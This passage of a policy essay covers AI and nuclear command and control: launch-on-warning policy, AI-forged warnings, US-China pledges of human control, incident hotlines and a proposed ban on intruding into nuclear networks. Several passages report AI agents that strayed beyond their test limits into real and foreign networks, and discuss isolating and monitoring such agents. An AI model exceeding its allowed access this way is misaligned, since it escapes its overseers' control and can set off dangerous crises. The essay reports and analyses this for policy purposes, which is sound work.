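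The most direct way to gain time is to give up launch on warning, so that a president could wait to see whether nuclear explosions confirmed a warning. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. A milder step is to keep the option but plan not to use it. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to seek ways to reduce the role of launch on warning in its plans while keeping the ability to do it. Neither the United States nor Russia has given up the option, and China appears to be acquiring it.

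Supporters of the present policy argue that the ability to launch quickly makes a surprise attack on missile silos pointless. If an enemy knew that the missiles would stay in the ground, it might hope to destroy most of them. Supporters also object to storing warheads apart from missiles, because in a crisis each side would rush to reattach them and might mistake the other's rush for preparation to attack.

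The second objection seems stronger than the first. Putting warheads back on missiles is visible and could start a race, whereas a president can decide not to fire early without moving anything. The first objection depends on how reliably the submarines would survive. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss whether future AI could make the oceans "transparent" by finding submarines that are now hidden. That would make waiting riskier and push governments towards launch on warning, at a time when AI was also making warnings easier to forge.

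AI could also give leaders more time to decide by processing sensor data faster. Vaddi thinks this might let a president decide more prudently, and McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI should greatly improve detection. But the extra minutes would help only if governments used them to check warnings, and the Pentagon mostly promotes AI as a way to act faster than an enemy. One participant in the Federation's meeting argued that the slowness of diplomacy and other human channels is valuable because it gives both sides a chance to hold back.

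### What AI companies can do

Most of the agents that strayed into real systems in 2026 did so during tests. Companies can reduce this risk by running tests on networks with no route to the internet, monitoring the agents, and stopping a test when an agent exceeds its limits. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. Isolation makes tests less realistic, however, and an agent may behave differently once it has access to the real internet.

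Prompt notice to governments matters because an intrusion is more frightening when it is unexplained. To avoid the delays of 2026, a company could keep someone on call at all hours who can quickly search its records for a particular intrusion. The answer would probably still come too late to help during a missile warning, but it might help in a confrontation that lasts days.

The law is only beginning to require such reporting. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a quiet intrusion into a foreign logistics network might not count. Rules for companies also don't cover an intelligence service that runs its own agents or a hacker who uses a downloaded model.

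### Pledges of human control

Agreements between governments could cover those intelligence services, but arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless suggests in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that AI in nuclear systems may be easier to agree on than other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. The centre has started a project to look for measures that China and various American leaders might accept.

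The existing pledges differ in form and wording.

| Commitment | Form | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy document | Partly: a human must take part in "informing" the president |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Statements of policy | Partly, in similar terms |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Accounts that each government published after a meeting | No |
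| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Orders, but not warnings |
| Presidents Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Spoken account by the US treasury secretary | No |

McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021, while working at the White House, that the United States promise to rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials found the idea odd, and McGuire thinks it got into the 2022 review partly because they had more important matters to argue about. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 also barred the use of AI to bypass launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. A later president can replace either document. The defence act is harder to undo, and it declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the need for human action to carry out a president's order.

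China had long resisted making a public declaration, but after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, considers it a success that both governments' accounts included the same sentence, but would not call it an agreement.

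In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions are not binding, but they let states without nuclear weapons formally raise the subject.

These pledges have some value because they make it harder for a government to automate a launch. Automation would remove the last person who might doubt a false warning. Governments are tempted to automate, though, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate, but has little hope of talking a machine out of it. Some teams in the Gray Region war game also planned to automate their launch.

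None of the pledges would have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because people read it, believed it and gave the orders. An analyst who forwards an AI-written summary satisfies even the American wording of 2022. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements have to turn it into working safeguards. Among other measures, Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These would limit what an AI system could do on its own, but they would not stop an official from acting on false information it supplied.

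### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this: that people must be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, since it would leave minor operations to machines. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons.

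China's published account is vaguer and does not mention military or nuclear decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

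Both governments published the short 2024 sentence. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action but rests on one official's memory of a conversation. Trump does not seem to be seeking a formal system. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents' differing positions on the day of the meeting. An unwritten understanding can still influence behaviour if both leaders pass it on to their armed forces, but later leaders will have no text to consult.

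### Incident channels and hotlines

The two governments made further written commitments in September, when Xi visited Washington. Both promised in published texts to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither defines an incident or specifies who would answer or how soon. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

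The channel could be useful if an American or Chinese agent strayed into the other country's networks. A quick message admitting this would spare investigators days of suspicion, but a denial sent over the channel would be no easier to believe.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine messages about minor incidents would help officials learn whom to call and how much to trust the reply.

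The United States and Russia have an older and more specific agreement, made in 1971, to notify each other immediately if they detect signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, or with related communications, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The drafters presumably had jamming and sabotage in mind, but the wording fits a cyber intrusion well, and the agreement has no expiry date. China is not a party to it, and a similar agreement between China and the United States would cover the case that matters most here without requiring either to admit to spying.

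Governments could go further and compare what their sensors detect. For some weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado monitored shared warning data together, because both countries feared that computer errors caused by the date change might produce a false alarm. The two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did. Few officers would rely on what a rival told them in a crisis. Still, data from separate sensors would provide an independent check that systems running the same software cannot, and a mismatch would give people a reason to re-examine a warning.

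All these links could fail in a war or a cyberattack. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, aims to build a communications system for leaders that would keep working when others had failed. It would carry only short, simple messages over several routes, using equipment simple enough for rival governments to inspect. This simplicity would help protect it from intruders, for the same reasons Lin gives for preferring a less complex command system. CATALINK is still a proposal, and getting rivals to trust the same device may be harder than building it.

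### Putting nuclear networks off limits

The most ambitious idea is for states to promise not to enter one another's nuclear command and warning systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed this in 2014. In a joint study in 2021, Chinese and American scholars explored ways for their governments to restrain such intrusions. No nuclear-armed states have agreed to make such a promise.

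A promise not to intrude on nuclear warning and command networks would be hard to verify. Inspectors can't count hidden code the way they count missile silos, and no government would let a rival search its warning computers for it. A state that found an intruder might be unable to prove who had sent it. The parties would also have to say which networks the promise covered, and a complete list would show attackers what to target. A vague promise would lead to disputes over shared systems, because the parties could disagree about whether a satellite that carries both nuclear orders and ordinary traffic was off limits.

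Some governments may not want the ban either. Spying on a rival's nuclear forces can warn of an attack, and sometimes provide reassurance that none is coming. In the Gray Region game, most teams that had a weapon against the enemy's command system chose to use it. A government with such a weapon may be reluctant to give it up in return for a promise it cannot check.

Supporters answer that the ban could work even if some violations went undetected. If defenders had a 20% chance each year of finding a given intruder, they would have a 67% chance of finding one that stayed for five years. The state behind it might then face a crisis over its broken promise. States have also made nuclear promises that nobody could verify. In 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, although crews could reverse this within minutes.

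The better argument for a ban is that it would give a government reason to tighten the rules for its own hackers. Intelligence agencies follow rules about whom they may spy on, and a political promise would give officials a reason to require senior approval before any operation near a foreign nuclear network. A government could adopt that rule for its own safety without waiting for other countries, since it has little to gain from an intrusion that its leaders never approved and cannot explain. AI agents strengthen the case because one badly worded instruction can now send hundreds of them into networks that no person has looked at first.

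Such a rule would not stop criminals, agents without an owner, or an agency's own agents that failed to recognise a nuclear network. A ban might also make a stray agent more dangerous, because a victim that may otherwise dismiss the intrusion as ordinary spying would see it as a deliberate breach of the agreement. States that want a ban would therefore also need the incident channel, with an agreed way to report that an agent has entered a prohibited network.
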